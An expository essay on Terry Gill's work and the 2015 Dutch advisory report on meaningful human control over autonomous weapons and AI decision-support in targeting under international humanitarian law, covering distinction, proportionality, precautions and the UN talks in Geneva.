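# Terry Gill on human judgment in AI-assisted targeting under the law of armed conflict

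## Who Terry Gill is and what the law of targeting requires

Terry Gill is emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam and a specialist in the rules on the use of armed force. In work written with others, he argues that people must make the assessments required by the rules on choosing and attacking targets, even when a weapon finds its own target or software proposes one. These rules are part of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how force is used during an armed conflict.

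The view that people must make these assessments can rest on either of two grounds. The law itself may reserve the assessments for human beings, in which case the requirement would stay the same even if machines improved. Or people may have to make them only because machines still make them badly, in which case the requirement would weaken as machines improved.

### Career and writings

Gill held the Amsterdam chair from September 2001 to September 2020. From 2005 to 2019 he also held the chair in military law at the Netherlands Defence Academy, where the Dutch armed forces train their officers, according to his profile at the University of Amsterdam. Much of his work outside the university has dealt with applying old rules to new ways of fighting. He was one of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual (2013), a study of how existing international law applies to cyber warfare, and he took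 part in the 2017 edition, which added cyber operations in peacetime. He chaired the study group of the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, that reported in 2017 on the conduct of hostilities in the 21st century. Between 2003 and 2008 he belonged to an expert group that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Asser Institute in The Hague convened to study when civilians who join the fighting lose their protection from attack.

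He has also worked for the state whose forces apply these rules, contributing to Dutch military manuals and to advisory reports for the government and parliament. In Gill's own post on *The Use of Force and the International Legal System* (2024) he calls himself and his co-author "practice oriented lawyers". (Amandeep Singh Gill, the diplomat who chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons and spoke about them in The Verge's *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018), is a different person.)

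Terry Gill produced nearly all of his work on autonomous weapons or AI jointly with others. *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015) is the fullest text. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) produced it jointly with a legal committee to which Gill belonged, the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), after the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence requested it in April 2015. Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant-general, chaired the joint committee that prepared the text. Its other members were Isabelle Duyvesteyn, Bibi van Ginkel and Mirjam van Reisen from the AIV, and Gill, Larissa van den Herik, Hans Lammers and Wouter Werner from the CAVV. Cees Homan, a retired major general, was corresponding adviser. The AIV and CAVV both adopted the report that October. It doesn't identify who drafted which passage, so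 its arguments are evidence of a position Gill shared with the seven other committee members and both advisory bodies, but not of what he would have written alone.

Two years later, Gill, van Haaster and Roorda (2017) published a chapter on drones and cyber operations, *Some Legal and Operational Considerations regarding Remote Warfare*. The chapter starts from the general agreement that IHL applies to these methods and then takes up the harder question of how to interpret IHL when applying it to them. Mark Roorda had already written a paper on how NATO's targeting procedure keeps autonomous weapons under human control, and the 2015 Dutch report relied on that paper for its account of the procedure.

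Gill's *The Jus ad Bellum Anno 2040* (2022) considers how political and technological change over two decades might alter the *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when a state may resort to force. Those rules are separate from IHL, which binds both sides however the war began. *The Use of Force and the International Legal System* (2024), which Gill wrote with Kinga Tibori-Szabó, a lawyer who has worked on UN war crimes investigations, also concerns the resort to force. Its index places autonomous weapons and AI on pages 229 to 232, in a chapter that also covers cyber operations, drones and hypersonic missiles. In *The Influence of Weaponry on the Jus ad Bellum* (2024), Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law who directed the Tallinn projects, quotes and agrees with the book's key sentence, which says that the decision to use force with such systems "will always be taken at the political/strategic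 level". That is a forecast about who starts wars, and it leaves open who must judge each target once a war is under way.

Gill's most recent work includes *A Research Agenda for Military Law* (2026), which he edited with Paul Ducheine, Peter Pijpers and Marten Zwanenburg. The four editors presented the book in *The Evolving Architecture of the International Law of Military Operations* (2026), an article on Articles of War, a forum of the Lieber Institute at West Point. In the article, they argue that the deeper legal challenge of military AI lies in decision-support software, not in the "killer robots" of public debate. The only chapter Gill wrote alone in the book concerns the *jus ad bellum*. He wrote another with Hans Boddens Hosang on reconciling the legal obligations that apply to military operations, and wrote the introduction and closing chapter with his co-editors. Klaudia Klonowska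 and Jonathan Kwik wrote the chapter on AI.

Gill was one of two supervisors of Kwik's dissertation at the University of Amsterdam, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024). In it, Kwik asks how field commanders can use existing targeting frameworks to comply with IHL when they order attacks with autonomous weapons. The dissertation is Kwik's work, and Gill may not share its conclusions. The same is true of a chapter on autonomous weapons and human control written for Gill in the volume colleagues put together to mark his retirement (2021).

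The selected publications on Gill's University of Amsterdam page include no solo work devoted to AI, and he appears not to have set out a view of it in any lecture or interview, in English or Dutch. His solo post of 2024 mentions new weapons technology in a single clause. His closest solo work is a chapter on cyber warfare, first published in 2015 and revised in 2021. It applies two of the three targeting rules, precautions and proportionality, to another technology that the drafters of those rules did not have in mind. A third edition of *The Handbook of the International Law of Military Operations*, the reference work he edits with Dieter Fleck, should appear in the first quarter of 2027.

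### The three targeting rules

These rules are set out mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States and Israel, never joined it, but distinction and proportionality still bind them as customary law, which is unwritten and arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

The first rule is **distinction**, set out in article 48. The parties must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct operations only against military targets. Under article 51, civilians may not be the object of attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a person's status can change within a day. The 2015 Dutch report lists the people whom a force may attack: members of the enemy's armed forces other than medical and religious staff,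 members of organised armed groups with a continuous combat function, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers stop being lawful targets as soon as they surrender or a wound puts them out of action.

Under article 52, an attacker may target an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge that carries the enemy's ammunition may be a lawful target this week but not next week, if the front has moved and only farmers cross it. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using a house, a school or a place of worship for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that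 the user cannot direct at a specific military target.

**Proportionality** applies after a target has passed that test. Article 51 prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If planners want to destroy an ammunition store and expect the blast to kill a family next door, the store is a lawful target, but they must still compare the family's deaths with what the loss of the ammunition would do to the enemy's operations. The Protocol gives no formula for this comparison. Large civilian losses may be lawful if the advantage is very great, and even one death may be excessive if the advantage is trivial. Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, an attack's lawfulness depends on what could be expected when the commander ordered it. It may have been unlawful even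 if, by luck, it kills nobody, or lawful even if it goes terribly wrong.

**Precautions in attack**, set out in article 57, turn these prohibitions into positive duties. The first is a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. In addition, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods with a view to avoiding, or at least minimising, civilian harm, for example by using a smaller bomb or striking an office at night when it is empty. They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it. Even after the order is given, an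 attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

What the law requires depends largely on the word "feasible", which many states read as what is practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. For example, a patrol under fire can verify less than a headquarters that has watched a building for a month.

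Lawyers use the standard of the reasonable commander to judge afterwards whether a commander applied these rules properly. The phrase is not in the Protocol. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal adopted the standard, observing that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably not give the same weight to military advantage and to civilian injury. The tribunal's judges put the test in similar terms in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

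The other half of the standard, that a decision is judged on the information available *at the time*, is older. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army. They did not come in force, so the destruction proved needless. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because he had judged the danger honestly on what he then knew. When the Netherlands ratified the Protocol in 1987, it similarly declared that commanders have to decide on their assessment of the information they have at the relevant moment. The standard protects a commander who makes an honest mistake but not one who ignored information within reach, because the test is what a reasonable person would have made of that information.

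### Weapons that attack and software that recommends

Military AI is too broad a category for a single answer under these rules. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that debate should focus on particular types of system and their military uses, and it examines decision support as a separate use. For targeting, the most important distinction is between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems.

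The 2015 Dutch report defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria without human intervention, after a human decision to deploy it, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. Its example is the Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft that flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks enemy radar installations that match its programmed criteria. Its operators know the type of target, the area and the length of the search, but not which radar it will hit.

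The last element of the definition excludes weapons that a person can still stop during an attack. The Goalkeeper, a gun system that defends Dutch warships against missiles, picks its own targets, but the committee did not class it as an autonomous weapon because a crew member can intervene or shut it down. The US Department of Defense does count weapons under such supervision as autonomous, so a claim about "autonomous weapons" can be true under only one of the two definitions.

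A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to people, who then decide. The best-known example comes from Gaza, where Israeli intelligence officers have described software that marks buildings and suspected members of Hamas as possible targets. According to Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*, such technology raised the number of buildings identified as targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, an increase that Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, had described in public. The intelligence officers report having just 20 seconds to decide whether a recommended target is legitimate. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and describes its systems as aids for analysts. If the officers are right, a person approved every target but had hardly any time to examine the reasons for choosing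 it.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, but they have no comparable forum for decision support. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, recommends that states consider whether they need one, bearing in mind the trade-offs between different approaches. It also urges policymakers to commission research on issues raised by decision support that the talks on autonomous weapons have left out or barely explored. The three targeting rules cover both technologies, but people apply them at different moments. Whoever launches a Harpy must judge an area and a type of target in advance, without knowing what the aircraft will find there. An officer reading a recommendation judges a particular building or person and can still reject the recommendation.

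## Why the targeting rules call for human judgment

The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the legal committee on which Gill sat make their case for human judgment in the second chapter of the 2015 Dutch report. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The targeting rules bind the people who plan an attack and decide to launch it, whatever weapon they use.
2. Applying the rules means assessing a particular situation, and part of that assessment is subjective.
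3. For at least ten years, weapons will be unable to make the assessment by themselves in most situations.
4. People must therefore make it.

The duty in the first premise does not by itself require human judgment. A commander must verify a target but can rely on radar, a drone's camera or another unit's report to do so. If a machine could reliably tell fighters from civilians, a commander could meet the duty by relying on the machine too. The conclusion follows only if no machine can do this, which is why the authors needed a forecast about machines' abilities.

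Their forecast covers most situations, but not all. The Harpy can already tell a military target from a civilian object because it attacks only a certain kind of radar installation. The authors expected autonomous weapons to generally satisfy the rules on the high seas, under water, in the air and in thinly populated areas. They had doubts about wars without a clear front line, where fighters operate among civilians and deliberately look like them.

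### Three hard cases

To illustrate the rule of distinction, the authors compare a civilian who is taking part in hostilities with one who fires a gun in the air at a wedding. Guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009, after the expert meetings in which Gill took part, sets three conditions for direct participation: the act must reach a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and be connected to one of the parties to the conflict. An observer watching through a drone would see both men lift a rifle and shoot. The difference lies largely in why they are shooting. The observer has to work that out from the guests, the decorated cars and some knowledge of how people in the district celebrate, and even a correct answer may soon be out of date.

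The authors also doubted that a weapon could recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. Their first chapter contains a partial counterexample, the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot that holds its fire when an intruder raises both arms. But the robot stands in the Demilitarised Zone between the two Koreas, which is closed to civilians, and it only has to recognise one unmistakable gesture. A badly wounded man may be unable to lift his arms, and a man lying still beside a rifle may be unconscious or waiting to ambush a patrol.

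An invented example shows the difficulty with proportionality. Planners expect either of two air strikes to kill six civilians. One would destroy the only bridging equipment with which an enemy tank brigade can cross a river tonight. The other would destroy a warehouse of spare tyres that the enemy can replace within two days. Both targets are military, but the six deaths are far more likely to be excessive in the strike on the tyres. If the attackers then learn that the brigade has orders to stay where it is, destroying the bridging equipment would achieve much less for the same six deaths. An attack that was lawful in the morning may therefore be unlawful by the afternoon, although nothing near the target has changed.

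Software can estimate the six deaths, but the value of stopping the brigade depends on the commander's own plan and on what the enemy will do next. The law gives no formula for weighing that value against lives, so two reasonable commanders might disagree. This is why the authors called the assessment of military advantage partly subjective and heavily dependent on context.

Precautions are hardest to apply when a target's surroundings change after somebody has approved the attack. Suppose that at dawn a headquarters approves an attack on a rocket launcher parked in an empty market, and by nine o'clock the stallholders have arrived. A pilot sent to bomb the launcher, or somebody watching a video feed, can see the crowd and call off the attack, as article 57 requires. If the headquarters instead sent an autonomous weapon at dawn to search the district for launchers, then under the 2015 definition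 nobody can stop it. Unless the weapon recognises that the crowd changes whether it may attack, it will act on the judgment made at dawn.

The authors argue that the commander must allow for this beforehand. Activation is the last moment at which a person can apply the three rules, so a long interval between activation and attack calls for more restraint. A commander who cannot rule out a market crowd should choose another weapon or attack at a different time.

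### Whether the law reserves these judgments for people

The argument in the 2015 Dutch report depends on the claim that only human beings can make these judgments well enough at present, not on the claim that the law reserves them for human beings however good machines become. According to the report, it makes no legal difference whether a person or an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target, since the same rules apply either way. The report calls it a hypothetical exercise to discuss whether weapons might one day apply the rules themselves.

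The authors looked for a prohibition on lethal force by autonomous systems in the principle of humanity, one of the foundations of IHL. The best-known expression of that principle is the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague peace conferences and reappears in Additional Protocol I. It states that people in situations no treaty covers remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause originally concerned civilians who took up arms against an occupier, and opponents of autonomous weapons now often rely on it. The authors found no rule, either in custom or following from IHL's founding principles, that forbids autonomous systems from using lethal force or requires enemies to meet face to face. They observe that armies have fought from a distance since the ballista, the giant crossbow of antiquity.

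The report's opening chapter describes an acoustic torpedo that Germany used in the Second World War. After travelling 400 metres, it switched on a set of microphones and steered itself towards the sound of a ship's propeller. The torpedo is a stronger precedent than the ballista, which shows that an attacker may kill from afar, because the ballista's crew still chose where to aim.

The authors gave the Martens Clause more weight in a later chapter on ethics. They accepted that it contributed to the bans on poison gas, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and that on one reading an act is not permitted merely because no treaty forbids it. But they thought the clause was difficult to apply to autonomous weapons because public conscience varies with culture and is hard to measure, and because there is no agreed interpretation of the clause. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur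 on extrajudicial executions, argued that the law assumes that a human decides whether to carry out a lawful attack, and that better compliance by machines would not be reason enough to hand them that decision. The authors replied that ethical objections raise no serious problem as long as people keep meaningful control over the weapon.

They do hold that humans should be responsible for all decisions on the use of lethal force, but they state this as their own position and do not derive it from a rule of IHL. They come closest to grounding it in law when they discuss policing, where human rights law allows lethal force only in narrowly defined situations. They write that lethal force in policing should always remain under human control, though part of their reason is technical. They thought it highly unlikely that any weapon would be able to weigh all the circumstances within the next few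 decades.

Jensen (2020), a more permissive writer, reads the law in much the same way. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* goes through article 57 clause by clause and finds that it requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must carry it out. The main textual dispute is over the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that IHL requires these people to make the judgments themselves. Jensen answers that the text does not clearly say so, and that the delegates who negotiated it were worried about rank. Switzerland, supported by several other states, feared that the phrase would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. This history doesn't help either side much, because the delegates plainly had people in mind but were debating which officers should decide rather than whether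 machines could.

Jensen also cites Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, who said in 2019 that the aims of the treaties are distinction, proportionality and precautions, not human control as such. The standard for a weapon should therefore be the best possible application of the law, which may turn out to be better than any human one. But Jensen concedes that machines in 2020 were incapable of human-like judgment. He also concedes that the duty to choose the least harmful of several similar targets inherently requires judgment, so a weapon would have to be shown capable of it, probably in the legal review that precedes its use. These concessions bring his position close to the Dutch one. Both texts accept that a machine might one day make the required judgments, but they disagree about whether human control should be the standard until then.

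Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that human judgment would still matter even if a machine applied the rules perfectly. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can follow IHL as well as people do, or better. But IHL only permits attacks on lawful targets and never requires them. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War of an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot and didn't. A weapon programmed to attack whatever the law allows would have fired, and an army of such weapons might use all the force the law permits, all the time. Because their argument rests on the capacity to choose rather than on compassion, it isn't defeated by the reply that soldiers also feel rage and fear.

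Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is strong morally but weaker legally. The law permits soldiers to hold fire, but that permission does not create a duty to keep someone in a position to do so. An artillery crew firing at coordinates twenty kilometres away cannot see the people it might spare either, and IHL allows artillery. A commander who decides not to send an autonomous weapon also holds back, though at an earlier stage. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument might give way if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that it would lose force if engineers built weapons that sometimes held fire, although they see few signs that states plan to build them.

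Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that existing IHL contains no explicit requirement of human control, and suggest that the Martens Clause could fill the gap. The 2015 Dutch report treats the three rules as already governing autonomous weapons in full, which would leave no gap to fill. Relying on general principles in this way is also risky. The 2009 Red Cross guidance used them to argue that soldiers must use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and important states and commentators rejected that part of it. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge this precedent and find more support for their requirement in human rights law.

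### Whether machines still cannot make them

If the law does not reserve these judgments for people, the argument depends on what machines can do. The authors' ten-year forecast, which ended in October 2025, covered all three rules, although they wrote of the foreseeable future when discussing distinction alone. In a later chapter, they thought a weapon able to comply with IHL without human intervention was unlikely to appear even in the next few decades. They expected the report to become dated and advised the government to review its relevance after five years.

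The forecast relies on an outdated picture of AI. The authors described computers as fast and accurate with quantities and increasingly good at identifying particular objects and persons, but far weaker than people at reasoning about context. They thought this was highly unlikely to change in the short or medium term. General-purpose AI models can now describe what is happening in a photograph and interpret it using background information. Shown a clear picture of the wedding, such a model might well recognise a celebration. A weapon, however, has to work from a distant and partial view, often within seconds and against an enemy trying to deceive it, and its user has to know beforehand how often it will be wrong.

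The military systems that lawyers discuss have performed narrower tasks. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, lists software that finds and classifies objects in video, picks out tanks from sensor data, or identifies targets for the French Rafale fighter. The paper also cites trials on recognising surrender from outward signs, such as raised hands or a white flag. These examples date from 2023 or earlier, and none involves weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. In 2025 Shany and Shereshevsky wrote that it was still debated whether autonomous weapons can outperform people, and they took no side.

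Now that the date has passed, a forecast from 2015 is no longer good evidence that weapons can't make the three assessments, though the passing of the date doesn't show that they can. The argument needs new evidence about a particular weapon in a particular setting. The authors would permit deployment only where it is almost certain that the weapon will not violate IHL, which suggests that anyone who wants to hand an assessment over to a machine must show that the machine can make it. Until somebody does, the conclusion that people must make the assessment still holds.

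The premise that the assessment is partly subjective is also open to challenge. Vestner argues that AI will make the law of targeting more objective, because programming it requires replacing the law's open-ended terms with numbers. To program doubt about whether a target is civilian, an armed force has to choose a level of certainty, such as 80 percent. To program feasibility, it might treat a precaution as not feasible if the precaution has less than a 20 percent chance of preventing civilian harm and would cause a serious military disadvantage. Researchers have already built a model of proportionality that assigns numerical weights to civilian harm and advantages such as ground gained or lower enemy morale.

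Some of the existing law can already be expressed in numbers. Vestner cites the 2017 report of the study group Gill chaired for the requirement that an attack should be highly likely to bring the advantage sought, and that likelihood can be stated as a percentage. Vestner expects that as forces get used to such figures, the standard of the reasonable commander will give way to one of statistical certainty, perhaps even where nobody is using AI. Vestner maintains the thesis in the final version of the paper, *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025). If the thesis is right, the law will move towards what machines can calculate, so machines will not have to learn to judge as people do.

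But someone has to decide how much uncertainty and civilian harm to accept. If a well-calibrated system is 80 percent certain of each target in a group, about one in five of those targets will not be military. Whether that is tolerable is a legal and moral judgment, and Vestner accepts that armed forces must make it when they set the threshold. Similarly, the method that American forces use to estimate collateral damage produces a figure for the civilians an attack may kill or injure, and the commander decides whether that figure is acceptable.

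Some of the law may also be lost in the conversion. Vestner thinks it plausible that forces will infer direct participation in hostilities from behaviour that fits a predefined pattern, much as some drone strikes have targeted unidentified people because of their behaviour. A man firing a rifle fits such a pattern whether he is celebrating at a wedding or taking part in an ambush.

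## Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control at the UN

People can apply the three rules to an autonomous weapon only before they activate it, so Gill and his fellow committee members had to work out what those people must know and decide. They called this "meaningful human control".

### The narrow loop and the wider loop

Specialists often classify weapons by a person's place in the "loop", the process of selecting and engaging targets. The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the legal committee took three categories from this literature. With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and the weapon only has to reach it, as guided missiles have done for decades. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets itself, as the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air-defence missile do, while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the weapon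 selects its targets and nobody can intervene. Only weapons in this last category, such as the Harpy, meet the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon.

Supervision may have little effect in practice. The authors admit that when a missile is approaching a ship, the operators of a defensive system may have too little time to prevent a mistaken shot. They can only shut the system down afterwards.

The authors then pointed out that "loop" can mean two things. The narrow loop is the selection and engagement of a specific target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, from setting objectives to assessing results. A Harpy leaves people out of the narrow loop, but people still decide whether to send it, where and against what. For the wider loop the authors used NATO's six-step targeting process, as Roorda had described it, and set out which rules matter most at each step:

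| Step | What people do | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | Set the aims of the operation | IHL as a guideline, alongside other law |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Identify military targets, and list what forces may not strike, such as hospitals | Distinction |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Match available weapons to targets | Distinction and precautions |
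| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Estimate civilian harm in detail and assign a weapon | Proportionality and precautions |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Plan for unexpected events, then activate the weapon | Proportionality and precautions |
| 6. Assessment | Check the results, the civilian harm and whether the force obeyed the law | All the rules |

The authors warn that this picture is simplified, since staffs often go back and forth between steps. An autonomous weapon starts to act by itself only during the fifth step, after people have fixed the type of target and the area and duration of the search. The definitive decision to use force therefore comes when a commander deploys the weapon, rather than immediately before it strikes.

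The authors even deny that the weapon decides anything, because it only follows rules people wrote and responds to signals from its sensors. This is a fair description of a Harpy, but it doesn't show that a person has judged each attack. Someone who orders an attack on any radar of a certain type has not considered the particular radar beside a clinic.

### The same weapon over a salt flat and over a town

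Suppose the enemy has placed its air-defence radars on an uninhabited salt flat. To clear a route for aircraft, a commander sends a Harpy-type weapon, which hunts such radars, to search the flat for two hours.

Before using the weapon, the commander must know which signals it responds to, how often it misidentifies them, and whether anything else on the flat gives off a similar signal. Reconnaissance must also show that no civilians are there and that none are likely to arrive within two hours. The commander doesn't need to know which radar the weapon will hit, because all of them are military and the explosion would kill nobody nearby.

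A week later the enemy has moved the radars into a town. One is in a disused brickyard and another is on the roof of an apartment block. The commander considers sending the same weapon with the same settings. It may recognise enemy radars as reliably as before, but the commander now has to know much more. If the town has an airport, its radar must be different enough from the military ones for the weapon to distinguish them. The commander must also know who lives and works around each military radar, and how that changes during the day.

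Even with all this information, the commander cannot tell which radar the weapon will find first. Destroying the one in the brickyard would probably harm nobody. Destroying the one on the roof might kill a dozen residents, and that radar might be only a spare. Both the civilian harm and the military advantage that the commander must compare to judge proportionality therefore depend on which radar the weapon attacks. The 2015 Dutch report states that a force cannot justify deploying an autonomous weapon if it cannot quantify the impact on civilians in advance. The second deployment may therefore be unlawful even if the weapon hits only military radars.

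The commander could make it lawful by having observers confirm that the brickyard is empty and by limiting the search to the brickyard and to ten minutes. But the commander would then have almost selected the target, and an ordinary guided missile might work just as well.

Article 36, a British campaign group named after a provision of Additional Protocol I, makes this point more generally, and the authors adopted its version. Human control decreases when a weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area, has a broader target definition, or works among more people and objects that might match that definition. The group gives the example of a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape, which might attack a school bus in a populated area.

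### What makes control meaningful

States had not agreed on a definition of meaningful human control in 2015. The authors began by excluding an obvious sham: an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, without any other information, does not exercise such control. They then endorsed three components that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had proposed at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington:

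1. People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed the weapon and tested it in realistic conditions, and its users have proper training.

The authors do not require a commander to see the target. A pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft often knows it only from instruments, and they accept that as an informed decision. They do require that people be able to anticipate roughly how a weapon will behave and to explain its behaviour afterwards. A weapon that rewrote its own rules during a mission might fail this test even if it performed well.

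The authors considered using "judgment" instead of "control" but rejected it as too weak. In their view, control always includes judgment, since somebody must judge whether to let a weapon select targets in a given setting, but a person can exercise judgment without having control. They also thought "judgment" suggested supervision.

Campaigners for a treaty object that a decision made only at deployment is too limited to count as control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, told the UN meeting in 2014 that a commander should be fully aware of the target area, able to react to any change there, and able to abort the attack quickly. The Harpy loitering munition meets none of these requirements. It also doesn't allow human control over each individual attack, which the campaign group Article 36 asks for.

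The authors replied that soldiers have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons let them abort an attack in flight. This is a good answer to the robot arms control group, whose standard would rule out most artillery, but a weaker one to Article 36, because a catapult's crew did control each individual attack.

Van den Boogaard and Roorda (2021) defend the wider view more fully in *'Autonomous' Weapons and Human Control*, a chapter in the volume honouring Gill. They argue that the debate has focused too much on the weapon. In their view, the law requires control over the effects of force, and armed forces can achieve it through human decisions made before, during and even after a weapon's use. Gill endorsed a similar argument in 2015.

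People take part somewhere in the targeting process for every weapon now in use, so if their participation were enough, the standard would never rule anything out. The 2015 version avoids this because it also depends on what those people know. In the example of the town, people take part in all six steps, and the deployment still fails for lack of information. The standard therefore restricts how forces use a weapon, whereas many campaigners want to restrict the weapons themselves. A practical reason for this is that outsiders can rarely check what a commander knew at the time of launch, and a rule about uses depends heavily on commanders applying it honestly. Still, even Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who wanted to halt the development of these weapons, thought that fixing the area and duration in advance might be a useful way to understand human control.

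Some governments object that existing law needs no additional standard. The authors partly agreed. They described meaningful human control as a standard derived from existing law and practice, and saw no need to make it a new legal norm. They thought it would be useful mainly when states review new weapons, as article 36 of the Protocol requires, and when engineers design them.

The authors gave several reasons for wanting control: it helps forces obey the three rules, it lets others hold particular people responsible, and the public expects it. If machines came to apply the rules reliably, the first reason would be much weaker, but the other two might not be. The case for meaningful human control could therefore outlast the technical limits that make human judgment necessary today, though only the first reason comes from the targeting rules themselves.

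### Fully autonomous weapons and a moratorium

The authors reserved the term "fully autonomous weapon" for a weapon that did not exist, one that would act on rules it had learned or made for itself and choose targets that nobody had programmed. It would run the entire targeting process, from formulating the military objective to choosing the time and place of attack, which would put people "beyond the wider loop". A Harpy is autonomous in the authors' sense but not fully autonomous, because people choose its mission.

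They thought nobody was likely to build a fully autonomous weapon within the next few decades, and doubted that any state would want one. They were more worried about a gradual loss of control. Weapons might learn to modify their instructions, computers might take over command functions and activate weapons by accident, or systems might become too complex for anyone to predict. They concluded that armed forces should not use a weapon if people no longer have meaningful control over it.

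Heyns had called in 2013 for a moratorium on testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until states agreed on a framework for them. The Dutch government asked for advice on this proposal, and the authors judged a moratorium neither expedient nor feasible at that time. They considered it unnecessary because people would stay in the wider loop for at least ten years and could ensure that each use was lawful, and unworkable because much of the technology comes from civilian industry and states had not agreed on what they would be suspending. Inspectors can look for plutonium, but they would struggle to prove that ordinary software was meant for a weapon. Only five states had supported a moratorium or ban at the UN meeting in April 2015: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. The authors added that advances in AI might force them to reconsider.

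They therefore conclude that the Dutch armed forces would need autonomous weapons to remain technologically advanced, but should always use them under meaningful human control. They recommend that, when buying such weapons, the government apply the article 36 review strictly, with human control as a benchmark, and insist on extensive testing in realistic conditions. Commanders should be trained in the ethical issues. Abroad, the Netherlands should press for quick agreement on definitions, with the "loop" understood as the whole targeting process. It should also press for more states to review weapons and share the results, and promote an interpretative guide to explain how existing law applies and collect good practice.

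### The talks in Geneva

The authors hoped that states would produce this guide under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties to the CCW held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and April 2015. The authors thought these meetings showed an emerging consensus that meaningful human control was a useful test. Since 2017 a formal group of governmental experts has continued the work. It has agreed on eleven guiding principles but not on a definition of an autonomous weapon.

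The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the legal committee updated their advice in 2021, and an English text followed in April 2022. Gill was neither on the committee that wrote the update nor among the experts it consulted, although his co-authors Paul Ducheine and Hans Boddens Hosang were consulted. The update's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons is therefore not evidence of his view.

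The new committee argued that existing law already prohibits these weapons, because they cannot apply the three rules and no human applies the rules for them. It wanted a CCW protocol to state the ban explicitly. It also recommended regulating "semi-autonomous" weapons, which leave room for human control. It replaced the vocabulary of loops, which had not helped the international talks, with a scale of five levels of autonomy.

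The change made the Harpy's classification less clear. The committee regarded weapons at the fifth level as fully autonomous and unlawful. These weapons select and attack targets according to goals that people set before or at activation, with no further human involvement. That description seems to fit the Harpy, yet the committee listed it as semi-autonomous. A ban could therefore cover a weapon already in service or only weapons that nobody has built, depending on which passage its drafters followed.

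In the *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), a letter to parliament, the Dutch ministers accepted the recommendation to seek a ban but warned that the definition would need great care. A definition that was too broad might outlaw the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, while one that was too narrow would achieve little. They reported that states had not agreed on whether to use the term "meaningful human control" or on what it meant. Rival terms included "sufficient human control", "appropriate human control" and "human judgement". The United States has long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive.

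The ministers declined to adopt their own definition, because defending a ship against a missile on the open sea requires a different degree of control from fighting a chaotic battle in a crowded city. They saw control as a way to preserve human judgment, because the three rules bind people. They noted that states in the expert group had agreed that such judgment needed to be preserved, but not yet on how.

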